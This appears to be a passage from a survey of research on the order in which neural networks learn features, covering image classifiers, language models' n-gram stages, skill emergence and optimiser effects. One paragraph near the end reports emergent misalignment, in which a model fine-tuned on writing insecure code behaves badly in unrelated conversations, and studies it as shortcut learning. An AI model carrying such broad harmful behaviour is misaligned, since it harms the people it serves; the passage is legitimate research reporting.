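If a network relies only on averages and covariances, giving images of one class the averages and covariances of another ("grafting") should make the network assign them to the second class. Removing all higher-order structure ("deleting") should also leave its accuracy unharmed.

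For a single pixel, grafting is a simple change of scale. Suppose the pixel has average 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1 in the original class, and average 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2 in the target class. The new value is

x′ = 0.6 + (0.2/0.1) · (x − 0.3)

so 0.35 becomes 0.7. For whole images, a matrix takes the place of the ratio 0.2/0.1. It makes all the covariances match those of the target class while moving the images as little as possible.

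In the 2024 experiments on CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt V2, a recent convolutional network, assigned more than 40 per cent of these edited images to the target class after about 1,024 of its 65,536 training steps. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and a network that recognised the original objects would score even lower. Every model tested peaked well above 10 per cent. A simpler edit, which matched the range of values of each pixel separately, had its greatest effect earlier, at about step 512. This was expected, because that edit mainly changes first-order statistics.

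The 40 per cent figure does not show that the network used only averages and covariances. The network did not assign more than half of the edited images to the target class. Higher-order structure may have influenced some of those answers, and others may have been mistakes by a network that had not finished learning.

In the deleting test, Belrose and colleagues generated images that matched the low-order statistics of real images and had as little other structure as possible. Accuracy on images that matched only first-order statistics peaked earlier and at a lower level than accuracy on images that also matched covariances. On some datasets, certain networks briefly classified images with independently drawn pixels more accurately than real photographs. The artificial CIFAR-10 images don't look like aeroplanes or frogs to a person, but they contained the information those networks were using.

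The networks became less sensitive to low-order statistics later in training, and by the end their accuracy on the altered or artificial images had often fallen below chance. Their early reliance on averages and covariances therefore did not determine what they used once trained. However, the shape of an object in these photographs gives information that averages and covariances miss, so a network can reduce its loss by using shape. A proxy that predicted the label perfectly throughout training would remove this incentive, but the experiment did not include one.

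Model size made little difference to the learning curves in the 2024 experiments, which covered five sizes of ConvNeXt V2 and five of Swin Transformer V2, an attention-based network. The largest Swin model had 49 million weights, so the experiments did not test much larger image models. Most runs used a variant of Adam, but the team also trained a third architecture with SGD to check that the result did not depend on the optimiser.

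The choice of dataset mattered more. On photographs of house numbers, no network classified images that kept only first-order information better than chance. The team suggests that the numbers vary so much in colour, font and background that average pixel values are of little use. On a set of larger photographs with ten classes similar to those of CIFAR-10, peak accuracy on images that kept second-order information was somewhat lower. Networks may start using higher-order structure sooner when images have more pixels.

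On MNIST, the networks lost little of their sensitivity to low-order statistics. Artificial digits that matched only the averages and covariances, with pixel values kept within the normal range, were clearly recognisable. This qualifies the argument in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) that classifiers need higher-order correlations. Their evidence was that digits such as 4 and 7 were easier to distinguish by how often three pixels in a fixed arrangement were all white than by how often two pixels at a fixed separation were both white. But both measures were averaged over all positions in the image, whereas the covariances in the artificial digits preserve each pixel's position.

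*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) instead removes low-order information from the training images. Removing the differences between class averages slowed learning by similar amounts in ConvNeXt V2 and in simpler fully connected networks. Removing the differences between class covariances had less effect on the ConvNeXts, and one method even improved their performance over training on the original images. This is probably because the method edits each class differently, which can introduce new higher-order differences between the classes. Another method avoids this problem by adjusting the pixels directly until the classes' averages and covariances nearly agree. The results confirm that class averages help networks learn quickly, but convolutional networks seem to depend less on covariances.

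As of November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still cites the studies by Refinetti's and Belrose's teams as the basis for the general claim. It notes that, because of the cost, researchers seldom run controlled experiments on training data at realistic scale.

### Does a Taylor expansion explain the order?

Belrose and colleagues also offered a mathematical reason for the order. A Taylor expansion writes a smooth function as a sum of powers. For a loss L that depends on one input x with average μ, the average loss is

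L(μ) + ½ · L″(μ) · E[(x − μ)²] + ⅙ · L‴(μ) · E[(x − μ)³] + …

where E means an average over the data and each prime mark stands for one differentiation. The average of x determines where we evaluate L and its derivatives. The next term contains the variance, the term after that contains a third-order statistic, and so on. With many inputs, the expansion contains all the covariances and higher-order combinations.

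If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, products of more pixels tend to be smaller. The factors ½, ⅙ and 1/24 also reduce the later terms. So higher-order statistics should have little influence on the loss at the start of training. Training gradually aligns the network's derivatives with the statistics of the data, and the team supposes that this makes the terms important roughly in order.

The argument for the start of training requires the terms to shrink faster than their number grows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives about 4.7 million products of two values and 4.8 billion products of three. The team expects the growth in number and the fall in size to roughly cancel if the pixels are independent, but neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated. The argument also assumes that the higher derivatives are not too large. A ReLU has a kink at zero. A smooth function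 can approximate it arbitrarily closely, but a very close approximation has very large higher derivatives near the kink.

The argument is even weaker when extended from the start of training to the later order of learning, because the expansion doesn't describe how the weights change. A term that is small at first can still grow quickly. If two classes have equal averages and almost equal covariances but very different third-order statistics, the expansion doesn't rule out the network learning the third-order difference first. The argument makes the usual order plausible but doesn't prove it, and the experiments are stronger evidence.

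The calculation for the single neuron avoids some of these problems because it follows the weights during training. In the neuron, each weight multiplies one input, so terms with more weights also contain more inputs. This is not true of deep networks. A network in the kernel regime, for example, is nearly linear in its weights but can be highly nonlinear in its inputs. Refinetti and colleagues add that an expansion around the starting weights soon becomes inaccurate in the feature-learning regime. Their network's results on the diffusion-model copy and the real photographs agreed for much longer.

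### Amplitude before phase

In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) found a cleaner way to separate covariances from higher-order structure. They wrote each image as a sum of waves of brightness, each with its own amplitude and phase. The frequencies of these waves describe the image, not the function that the network learns.

In images whose statistics are roughly the same everywhere, such as a patch of cloth, the amplitudes determine the covariances between pixels, and the phases affect only higher-order statistics. Phases carry much of what people recognise. When the researchers combined the phases of a bird photograph with the amplitudes of a snake photograph, the result looked like a noisy picture of the bird.

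Researchers trained a two-layer network with 30 hidden units to distinguish cotton from lace in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They then swapped the phases of test images between the two classes and labeled each altered patch by the material that supplied its amplitudes. When the network first began to improve, its loss was about the same on the original and altered patches, which shows that it was using amplitudes. Later, its performance on the altered patches deteriorated relative to the originals because it had begun to use phases.

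To test how hard phases are to learn on their own, Ricci and colleagues constructed two classes of noise-like inputs, with N values in each input. The classes had identical averages and covariances and differed only in the phase of one wave. The team proved that when all the waves are equally strong, a single neuron trained by SGD on fresh examples learns nothing about the difference from far fewer than N³ examples, but succeeds with many more than N³ · log²N. The cube arises because the task's information exponent is 4. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, N is 256 and N³ is about 17 million.

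In the cloth experiment, however, the network began to use phases soon after amplitudes. This is probably because wave amplitudes in natural images follow a power law, falling roughly in proportion to 1/frequency, so a few low-frequency waves account for much of the variation.

The researchers tested this by training networks on altered versions of the cloth images. In one version they set every amplitude to 1, and in another they gave both materials the amplitudes of cotton. In both versions only the phases distinguished the materials, but learning started much sooner with the cotton amplitudes. The same happened when they trained a ResNet18 on ten broad ImageNet classes, and on CIFAR-100 with either SGD or Adam. Although the shared amplitudes carried no information about the label, they helped the networks learn from the phases.

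### How strong waves make phases easier to learn

Let α be the overlap between a neuron's weights and the wave whose phase distinguishes the classes. With random starting weights, α is about 1/√N. The part of the loss that rewards the neuron for finding the phase is roughly proportional to

λ² · α⁴

where λ is the variance of that wave. If all waves have variance 1, this is about 1/N² at the start. If λ grows in proportion to √N, the factor λ² equals N and the signal rises to about 1/N. For N = 256, it is then about 256 times as strong. In the language of information exponents, the problem changes from exponent 4 to exponent 2, and the number of examples should fall from N³ to about N, apart from logarithmic factors.

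The N³ result for equally strong waves is a theorem, but the figure for the power law is a conjecture. Ricci and colleagues calculated the average direction in which training moves the weights and left part of the effect of random noise for future work. Their theory also replaces the smooth power law with a small number of very strong waves.

A simulation with N = 300 illustrates how the strong waves help. The inputs contained six strong waves, only one of which had a phase that depended on the class. The neuron first aligned its weights with the strong waves in general, including those useless for the task, then turned towards the useful wave and lost its alignment with the others. This took fewer than N³ = 27 million examples. The neuron had found the group of strong waves after about 100,000 steps, but the loss began to fall only after about a million. A network can therefore make progress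 towards a higher-order feature while its loss stays level.

Image generators can also learn averages and covariances before higher-order structure. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained a network to remove noise from greyscale CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 1,000 training steps, it removed noise equally well from real images and from Gaussian images with the same averages and covariances. It then did better on the real images, so it had begun to use their higher-order structure.

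To explain the delay, the team studied a simple model with two special directions in data with d coordinates. One direction can be detected from covariances, while the other requires higher-order statistics. A single-neuron denoiser needs slightly more than d examples to find the first direction. If the hidden quantities behind the two directions are independent, it needs at least about d³ examples to find the second. With 100 coordinates, that means hundreds of examples for the first and at least about a million for the second. But if the hidden quantities are positively correlated and the starting weights have suitable signs, the neuron can find both directions from slightly more than d examples.

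Bardone and colleagues note that the case with isolated higher-order structure cannot explain how soon their image network moved beyond covariances. Real images probably contain links between low-order and higher-order structure that make the higher-order structure easier to find. These links play a role similar to that of the early terms of a staircase function. In the phase experiments, the low-order structure was the shared amplitudes, which helped even though they did not predict the label at all.

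This makes the underlying preference harder to identify. Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may favour patterns that occur disproportionately often in the training data. Networks would then learn low-order statistics and low frequencies first because nature, or the way people collect data, makes such patterns common. The phase experiments fit this idea only loosely, since they varied the strength of waves and not how often a pattern occurred.

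Biderman and colleagues also describe OpenFold, a 2024 reproduction of the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2, which seemed to learn the dimensions of space one after another. Its early predictions were close to the best flattened versions of the final three-dimensional structures. No existing account clearly covers this case. It resembles learning the directions of greatest variation first, but it concerns the shape of the output rather than the statistics of the input.

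## From word counts to longer patterns in language models

Language models also learn low-order statistics early, which in text are counts of words and short phrases. They process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and most learn to predict each token from the ones before it. Their loss is large when they give the actual next token a low probability.

The simplest predictor ignores the context and assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training text, called its unigram frequency. A bigram predictor also uses the previous token, so it assigns "York" a high probability after "New". A trigram predictor uses the previous two tokens. N-gram statistics record how often each sequence of n neighbouring tokens occurs.

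### Why n-grams count as low-order statistics

Averages and covariances are defined for numbers, so we must first turn tokens into numbers. In 2024 Belrose and colleagues used the simplest code, which represents each token as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The token's own entry is 1 and all others are 0. If the vocabulary contains only "apple" and "pear", then "apple" becomes (1, 0), "pear" becomes (0, 1), and the text "apple pear" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1).

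Consider four texts: "apple pear" twice, "pear apple" once and "apple apple" once. The first entry is 1 in three of the four, so its average is 3/4, which is the frequency of "apple" in first place. The fourth entry has an average of 1/2, the frequency of "pear" in second place. The product of these two entries is 1 only for "apple pear", so the average of the product is the frequency of that bigram, 1/2. The covariance is

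1/2 − (3/4 · 1/2) = 1/8

It is positive because "pear" follows "apple" more often than their separate frequencies would predict.

Belrose and colleagues' theorem generalises this example. Multiplying k different entries and averaging over texts gives how often k particular tokens occur together at k particular positions. The order of a statistic is therefore the number of tokens it combines. Real models replace the zeros and ones with learned lists of numbers called embeddings. Because this step is linear, two collections of text with the same token statistics up to order k also have the same embedding statistics up to order k.

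The theorem covers pairs of tokens with gaps between them, such as "the" followed two places later by "dog". The experiments left these pairs out because including them would have used too much memory. Text that matches only the bigram frequencies therefore preserves just part of the second-order structure.

### Loss on unigram and bigram text

The experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints and between 14 million and 12 billion weights. Belrose and colleagues generated unigram text by drawing each token independently according to its frequency in Pythia's training data. For bigram text, they drew each token according to how often it follows the previous token in that data. Both kinds of text look like nonsense but, like the team's artificial images, keep the low-order statistics of the real data.

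In these 2024 tests, the loss on both kinds of text fell steeply to a minimum between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. The minimum for unigram text came earlier and was higher. Even a perfect predictor would have a higher loss on unigram text (2.89 bits per byte) than on bigram text (2.04). Both early minima came within the first 0.2 per cent of Pythia's 143,000 training steps.

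The rise probably has the same cause as in image classifiers. A model that has learned longer patterns predicts them in the artificial text, where they are missing. The second fall did not occur in the image experiments. Belrose and colleagues attribute it to in-context learning, in which the model uses the earlier part of a text to predict the rest.

To check this, they measured the largest model's loss at each position in the text. Early in training, the loss was the same at every position, but later it was lower towards the end of each text, where the model had more context. On unigram text, some of this improvement had appeared by step 1,000, close to the turning point. On bigram text, it appeared only after step 8,000, long after the loss had begun to fall. In-context learning may therefore only partly explain the results on bigram text.

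The loss on trigram and four-gram text never rose, though it stayed level for a while on trigram text. The evidence that models learn a statistic and then move away from it is therefore limited to unigrams and bigrams.

Random seeds made very little difference across repeated runs, with ten runs for each of the three smallest models tested this way and five for a model with 410 million weights. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start of training also did not consistently change the shape of the curves. Model size mattered late in training, when the smaller models got worse at the artificial text again. Belrose and colleagues speculate that larger models have enough capacity to retain the n-gram statistics they learned early.

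Work in simpler settings may explain the stages. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) studied transformers trained to infer n-gram statistics from their context. When the text followed a four-gram rule, the loss plateaued at the levels that lower-order predictors would reach. The paper proves that, in the limit of long texts and large weights, these predictors are near-stationary points, where the gradient almost vanishes. These points resemble the saddles in deep linear networks.

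After learning short n-grams, models sometimes learn hierarchical structure instead of longer n-grams. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) trained transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar with a hidden tree structure. At first the loss matched the value calculated for trigram statistics. In later stages the models learned the tree structure.

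### Copies of a text with limited interactions

Counting n-grams quickly becomes impractical as n grows. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens has 100 million possible bigrams and a trillion possible trigrams. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) avoided counting by training models that can combine only a limited number of tokens. They then used these models to generate "clones" of a text collection.

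The limited models fill in a missing token from the tokens on both sides. They use a simplified form of attention in which the influence of one position on another is fixed and doesn't depend on the tokens there. With one layer, the prediction is a sum of separate contributions, so each term links the missing token to just one other. With two layers, the model squares the output of the first layer before passing it on. Squaring a sum produces products:

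(a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b²

The second layer can therefore link the missing token to two others at once. Each further layer doubles the number of tokens in a product, so n layers can capture interactions among up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens, which is 3 for two layers, 9 for four and 33 for six. Unlike the tokens in an n-gram, these can be anywhere in the text.

To make a clone, Rende and colleagues started from 620 texts in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They repeatedly hid one token and let the limited model propose a replacement, which a standard sampling rule accepted or rejected. The three-token clone contains fragments such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball."

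They then trained an ordinary transformer on the original stories and tested it on the clones. The transformer had the same architecture as BERT, a well-known model that fills in missing tokens. In this 2024 experiment, the loss was almost the same on every clone for about the first 6,000 steps, then began to differ between them.

| Interactions in the test text | When the loss levelled off |
|---|---|
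| Up to 3 tokens | About step 10,000 |
| Up to 9 tokens | About step 30,000 |
| Up to 33 tokens | Still falling at step 100,000 |
| No fixed limit (clone from a BERT model) | Still falling at step 100,000 |

The same pattern appeared on Wikipedia articles. It also appeared in a small GPT-style model that predicted the next token, where the loss on clones with low-order interactions levelled off within 500 steps.

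The loss on the three-token clone levelled off, whereas Pythia's loss on bigram text rose again. This is probably because the clone is closer to real stories than bigram text is, so longer patterns mislead the model less. The clones may also retain traces of the real stories they started from. That seems less likely because continuing the replacement process from 20 passes to 70 barely changed the loss, but Rende and colleagues could not rule it out. The experiment jumps from 3 tokens to 9 and then 33, so it can't show whether the model learned four-token interactions before five-token ones.

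A three-layer version of the limited model learned from artificial data containing interactions among exactly four tokens. Its loss plateaued first at the level of the best pairwise approximation, then at the level of the best three-token approximation, before falling to its final level. The third layer's weights changed first, then the second's, then the first's. Skip connections carry the tokens directly to the third layer, so it can learn pairs without using the earlier layers.

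### Predictions on ordinary text

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tested how closely models follow n-grams in ordinary sentences, which performance on artificial text does not show. It compared the probabilities that models gave to words in these sentences with n-gram probabilities from the models' own training data. The 1,418 checkpoints included transformers with 14 million to 12 billion weights and small models of two other kinds, Mamba and RWKV, which process a text in sequence and carry a summary forward. The main analysis used about 78,000 words in sentences that did not appear in the training data.

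In every model, the predictions correlated most strongly with unigram frequencies early in training, and the correlations with longer n-grams, up to five words, peaked progressively later. Architecture made little difference. When the team trained the three kinds of model on the same text in the same order, the models' word probabilities correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards.

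Common words also tend to occur in common phrases, so these correlations cannot separate the effect of a word's frequency from that of its context. Michaelov and colleagues therefore fitted a combined formula at each checkpoint:

log p(word) ≈ a · log(unigram frequency) + b · log(5-gram probability) + c · similarity

with a constant added and all quantities put on the same scale. Similarity measures how close the word's meaning is to that of the words before it.

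| Phase | Weight on word frequency (a) | Weight on 5-gram probability (b) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Rises sharply | Stays near zero or dips slightly |
| Second | Falls | Rises sharply |
| Third | Settles | Settles |

The weight on similarity rose early and remained positive. When *a* peaked, the formula explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. This share later fell, most sharply in the largest models, but stayed above half.

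In larger models, a fell more and b rose more, so these models moved further from low-order statistics. Even later in training, models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram probabilities alone would predict. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that models overweight word frequency. Some of this emphasis on frequency may be reasonable, though, because many five-word sequences are so rare that their counts are unreliable, and a good predictor should then rely partly on how common the word is.

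Larger models may be better at distinguishing between kinds of text, which would reconcile the effect of size with the 2024 Pythia results, in which larger models stayed better at n-gram text late in training. They could use long contexts in normal sentences and return to simple frequencies when the context is random. Good performance on bigram text therefore doesn't mean that a model relies on bigrams elsewhere.

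The sequence holds over an almost thousandfold range of transformer sizes, but the effect of size on its timing is inconsistent. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier, while the larger of two GPT-2 sizes entered them later. The evidence on other architectures is more limited, because the Mamba and RWKV models had fewer than 170 million weights and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

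### Bigram predictions inside trained models

A model can still compute bigram predictions internally after its outputs no longer resemble them. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched the non-embedding weights of trained models for a small set that would produce bigram predictions when the rest were set to zero. They selected which weights to keep without changing their values, and kept the embeddings in every subnetwork.

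They found such subnetworks in Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to about a billion weights. Token by token, the subnetworks' losses correlated with those of a true bigram predictor at 0.96 or higher, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the full models. Subnetworks with more than about 10 million weights did little better, whatever the size of the full model. In the largest Pythia model they tested, 0.17 per cent of the weights outside the embeddings were enough for a correlation of 0.959.

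The subnetworks in that model matched bigrams best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions had been closest to bigrams. The model was evidently still improving its bigram knowledge while its overall predictions were moving away from bigrams. Later the bigram information became less compact. A subnetwork of 500,000 weights reached a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at the end of training.

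Finding a subnetwork is not strong evidence on its own, because the search also had some success in untrained models, particularly when they were given trained embeddings. Chang and Bergen therefore removed the bigram weights from trained models, which then produced incoherent text that repeated a single common token. Removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. The bigram weights are clearly important, but they may also serve other functions, so this result doesn't prove that bigram prediction itself is essential.

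In 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers, which kept what they shared with a linear rule as they learned more. In both cases, later learning seems to build on the early solution rather than replace it completely.

### Simple patterns or frequent ones?

In text, the length of a pattern is hard to separate from its frequency. Every occurrence of "in New York" is also an occurrence of "New York", so a phrase can never be more common than the shorter phrases it contains. Because the loss is an average over tokens, common patterns also contribute more to each weight update. A model that simply learned the most frequent patterns first would therefore tend to learn short n-grams before long ones.

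That would fit Biderman and colleagues' suggestion that networks favour frequent patterns. Frequency clearly matters among patterns of the same order. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that models learn common tokens earlier than rare ones across the whole range of frequencies.

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of frequency by changing the training data. They trained models with 163 million weights on ordinary text mixed with a small share of sentences that correctly compared two countries. They then asked the models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears more often in the text, but Brazil has the larger area. At each checkpoint, they measured how well three rules accounted for the answers: choosing the more frequently mentioned country,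 choosing by position in the question, and comparing the true areas.

At first, the models chose the country that was mentioned more often. This tendency peaked at step 200 and faded by about step 1,000. Their later behavior depended on the number of comparison sentences.

| Share of comparison sentences in training | What followed the frequency rule |
|---|---|
| 0 or 0.01% | Choosing by position, until the end of training |
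| 0.1% | Choosing by position, then the correct comparison from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | The correct comparison, within the first 1,000 steps |

The frequency phase was essentially the same even without any comparison sentences. The models evidently did not need to learn that frequency could serve as a proxy for size, although frequently mentioned countries do tend to be larger. The models were probably just predicting common words, as in the first phase that Michaelov and colleagues describe.

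When the team made all countries about equally common in both kinds of text, the frequency phase nearly disappeared and the models learned the correct comparison earlier. The frequency phase shrank partly because of the design, since there was no longer a clearly more frequent country to choose. The earlier learning is more informative, although rare countries also appeared in more training sentences, which may have helped the models learn their sizes. Even late in training under the natural distribution, models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent country.

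The experiment supports Biderman and colleagues' suggestion for the first phase, but frequency does not obviously explain why choosing by position came next. Chan and colleagues found the same order of phases in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion weights, trained on natural text alone. However, not every phase appeared for every task and model size.

### From copying to multistep reasoning

N-grams describe only part of what a language model learns. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the order in which models acquire recognisable skills. Their "Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis" is that this order is stable across models and that combined skills emerge after their components.

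The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. One simple task turns "run" into "running", another changes a letter to upper case, and a composite task turns "run" into "RUNNING". Other tasks involve translation, facts about countries, pronouns, logic and arithmetic. The researchers ran the tasks on about 20 checkpoints from each of ten models, which came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion weights. They counted a skill as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, which was 80 per cent in the main comparison.

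The language models first learned to copy a string of letters. They then learned many simple string operations, as well as how to find facts in a short passage and work out whom a pronoun refers to. They learned logic and simple world knowledge later, and multistep arithmetic and more complex reasoning last.

To compare two models, Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by when they emerged in each model and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Over all 45 pairs of models, it averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The correlations for individual pairs suggest that model size affects the order.

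| Pair of models | Same family? | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-2 13B | Yes | 0.93 |
| OLMo-2 7B and Crystal 7B | No | 0.92 |
| OLMo-2 1B and Pythia 1.4B | No | 0.92 |
| OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-2 13B | Yes | 0.72 |
| OLMo-2 13B and Pythia 410M | No | 0.64 |

The smallest OLMo-2 model learned in an order closer to that of a similarly sized Pythia model than to that of the largest OLMo-2 model. Crystal's training data contained much more computer code than those of most other models, yet its order was close to that of OLMo-2 7B. So the broad sequence holds across model sizes, but size seems to alter its details at least as much as training data does.

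The scoring method may make the orders look more alike than they are, because it puts all the tasks a model never learned into one group at the end. More than a third of the composite tasks involve reversing a word, and most models failed at such tasks throughout training. These shared failures count as agreement, although they are not evidence of the order in which models learn.

The correlation also depends on the choice of threshold. When Liu and colleagues defined emergence as reaching a set fraction of each model's own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for one pair it was only 0.08. They reasonably prefer the fixed threshold, because a model whose best accuracy on a task is 10 per cent would reach 80 per cent of its best at 8 per cent accuracy, when it still cannot do the task. But with a fixed threshold, the shared order is the order in which skills become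 usable, which may differ from the order in which models start to learn them.

In most of the cases examined (54 of 76), the composite skill emerged no earlier than either of its components. In 19 cases it emerged before one component, and in 3 it emerged before both. Those three all involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task used a whole sentence, while the composites listed used a single word, so the simple version may have been harder.

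If models reuse earlier skills, earlier training on related structure should help. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a small model on formal logic before ordinary text in *Logic Before Language*. It reached 80 per cent average accuracy on 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks, including some composite ones, with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model without the logic training. This shows that general structure can carry over, but because most of these tasks don't have logical derivations as components, it doesn't show that each skill depends on particular earlier ones.

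Low n-gram order explains little of the sequence in which Liu and colleagues found that models learned skills. Models learned to copy random strings first, but n-gram counts cannot predict a string that never occurred in the training data. The composite tasks are more complex because they combine simpler ones, which fits most of the cases in which models learned the components first. Composition does not explain why models learned to copy before they learned to name a country's currency, since neither task is built from the other. Frequency is a plausible reason, because repetition is common in text and many individual facts are rare. Chan and colleagues varied how often countries appeared in the training data, but Liu and colleagues used existing models and so could not do the same for skills.

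## Whether pretraining, the optimiser or the data order changes the sequence

Chan and colleagues changed how often countries appeared in the training text, which altered the order in which language models learned. Designers may also be able to alter the learning order by starting from pretrained weights instead of random ones, choosing a different optimiser, or presenting the same examples in a different order.

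### Features that a pretrained network already has

Pretraining means training a network on a large, general dataset, and fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower task. The network starts fine-tuning with a useful representation, the list of numbers that its hidden units produce for each input. How simple a function is for the network then depends on this representation as well as on the raw pixels or tokens.

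Whether a photograph shows a dog, for example, is a complicated function of its pixels. A network pretrained on animal photographs may represent the answer along a single direction, so that a linear rule can extract it. The brightness of one corner pixel is a trivial function of the input, but the representation may retain almost no information about it. In fine-tuning, the presence of a dog could therefore be easier to learn than the pixel's brightness.

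The kernel calculation shows how much the strength of a feature matters. Suppose we keep the pretrained layers fixed and train only a new final layer, starting from zero, on squared error. The kernel is then

K(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′)

where φ(x) is the representation of x. If the features are uncorrelated and lie along separate directions, the eigenvalue for each one is proportional to its share of the representation's variance. The network therefore learns a feature with 50 per cent of the variance ten times as fast as one with 5 per cent. When it has removed 90 per cent of the error on the first, it has removed only about 21 per cent of the error on the second.

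Gaps this large occur even between features that a network has learned equally well. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to match a single input, and another had to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both features perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that, in the last hidden layer of such a network, the easy feature accounted for more than half of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent.

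The easy feature may have had an advantage because the network learned it first. A 2024 experiment tested this by fully training the network on the hard feature before adding the easy one. The gap between the two features narrowed, but the easy one still dominated.

Another cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. To compute the XOR of X and Y, it can combine "X or Y" with "not both", or "X without Y" with "Y without X". These methods use different intermediate features, which spreads the variance over more directions. The 2024 analysis therefore also counted all the variance that depended on the four relevant inputs in any way. The gap stayed large when the network learned both features together but vanished when it learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature then accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one.

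These differences affect later learning. In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the representations, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When both were weak predictors, the classifiers relied on them about equally. As both became more reliable, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. But the easy feature was also simple in the raw inputs, so the experiment cannot show that classifiers would favour a strongly represented feature even if it were complex in the input.

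In 2024 the same team came closer to separating the two by training ResNets to report the colour, texture and shape of an object in an image. The networks learned colour first and shape last, yet shape accounted for the most variance in the final pooling layer. A classifier trained later on a task solvable from either colour or shape might therefore favour shape, but the team tested later classifiers only on the small networks. The result also depended on the architecture and the task. Convolutional networks without skip connections favoured colour, and ResNets favoured colour and texture over shape when the images contained three objects and the labels had only two values.

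Pretraining does not necessarily change the usual order, since the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet18 that Refinetti and colleagues studied in 2022 still relied on averages and covariances early in its new training. But a pretrained network can also forget features it has already learned. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) examined vision models fine-tuned on images that contained a proxy. Encoding of the proxy occurred mostly in the earlier blocks of layers, and forgetting of the intended feature occurred mostly in the later blocks. This analysis compares layers, not moments in training, so it doesn't establish which change came first.

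In language models, one example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains this as shortcut learning. The gradient does not separate the signal for the task from a factor that merely accompanies it in the data, so the model learns both at once. If a pretrained model already has a strong feature for harmful intent, that broad trait could be easier to learn than the narrow skill. The paper's account is compatible with this, but it does not establish that the model learns the trait first.

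Tasks that a model represents in similar ways also tend to improve at similar times during pretraining. Liu and colleagues summarised a model's internal state on each task as a vector. They then used the model's progress on tasks with similar vectors to predict how its accuracy on a composite task would develop. The predictions explained on average 68 to 84 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. This correlation doesn't show that the representation determines the timing.

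### Adam, SGD and Muon

The optimiser can change the order in which a network learns features, because it determines how far each weight moves for a given gradient. If the gradient is 1 for a weight that carries a proxy and 0.01 for a weight that carries the intended feature, SGD moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so its first step moves both weights equally far.

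*The Rich and the Simple* compares gradient descent with Adam on a task with three clusters of points. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. Horizontal position separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions, that gradient descent makes every unit use only horizontal position, which gives a straight boundary. With a simplified version of Adam, some units use both horizontal and vertical position, which bends the boundary. On new data of the same kind, Adam's boundary was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points more accurate.

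The difference was much larger when a proxy was present.

| Task | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch | Accuracy after swapping the patch colours (%) | 66.6 | 86.0 |
| Digit joined to a vehicle photograph | Accuracy in the worst group (%) | 0.8 | 14.2 |
| Digit joined to a vehicle photograph | The same, after refitting the last layer on balanced data (%) | 71.0 | 84.7 |
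| Staircase function with a one-input proxy | Correlation with the intended feature, after refitting the last layer | 0.51 | 0.87 |

In the second task, the digit agreed with the label 95 per cent of the time and the vehicle always did. With SGD, the network got almost every example wrong in its worst group, the combination of digit and vehicle on which it was least accurate. Refitting the last layer raised accuracy on that group to 71 per cent, so the network had learned a good deal about vehicles that its original last layer hardly used. With Adam, the network did better but still got most of the group wrong.

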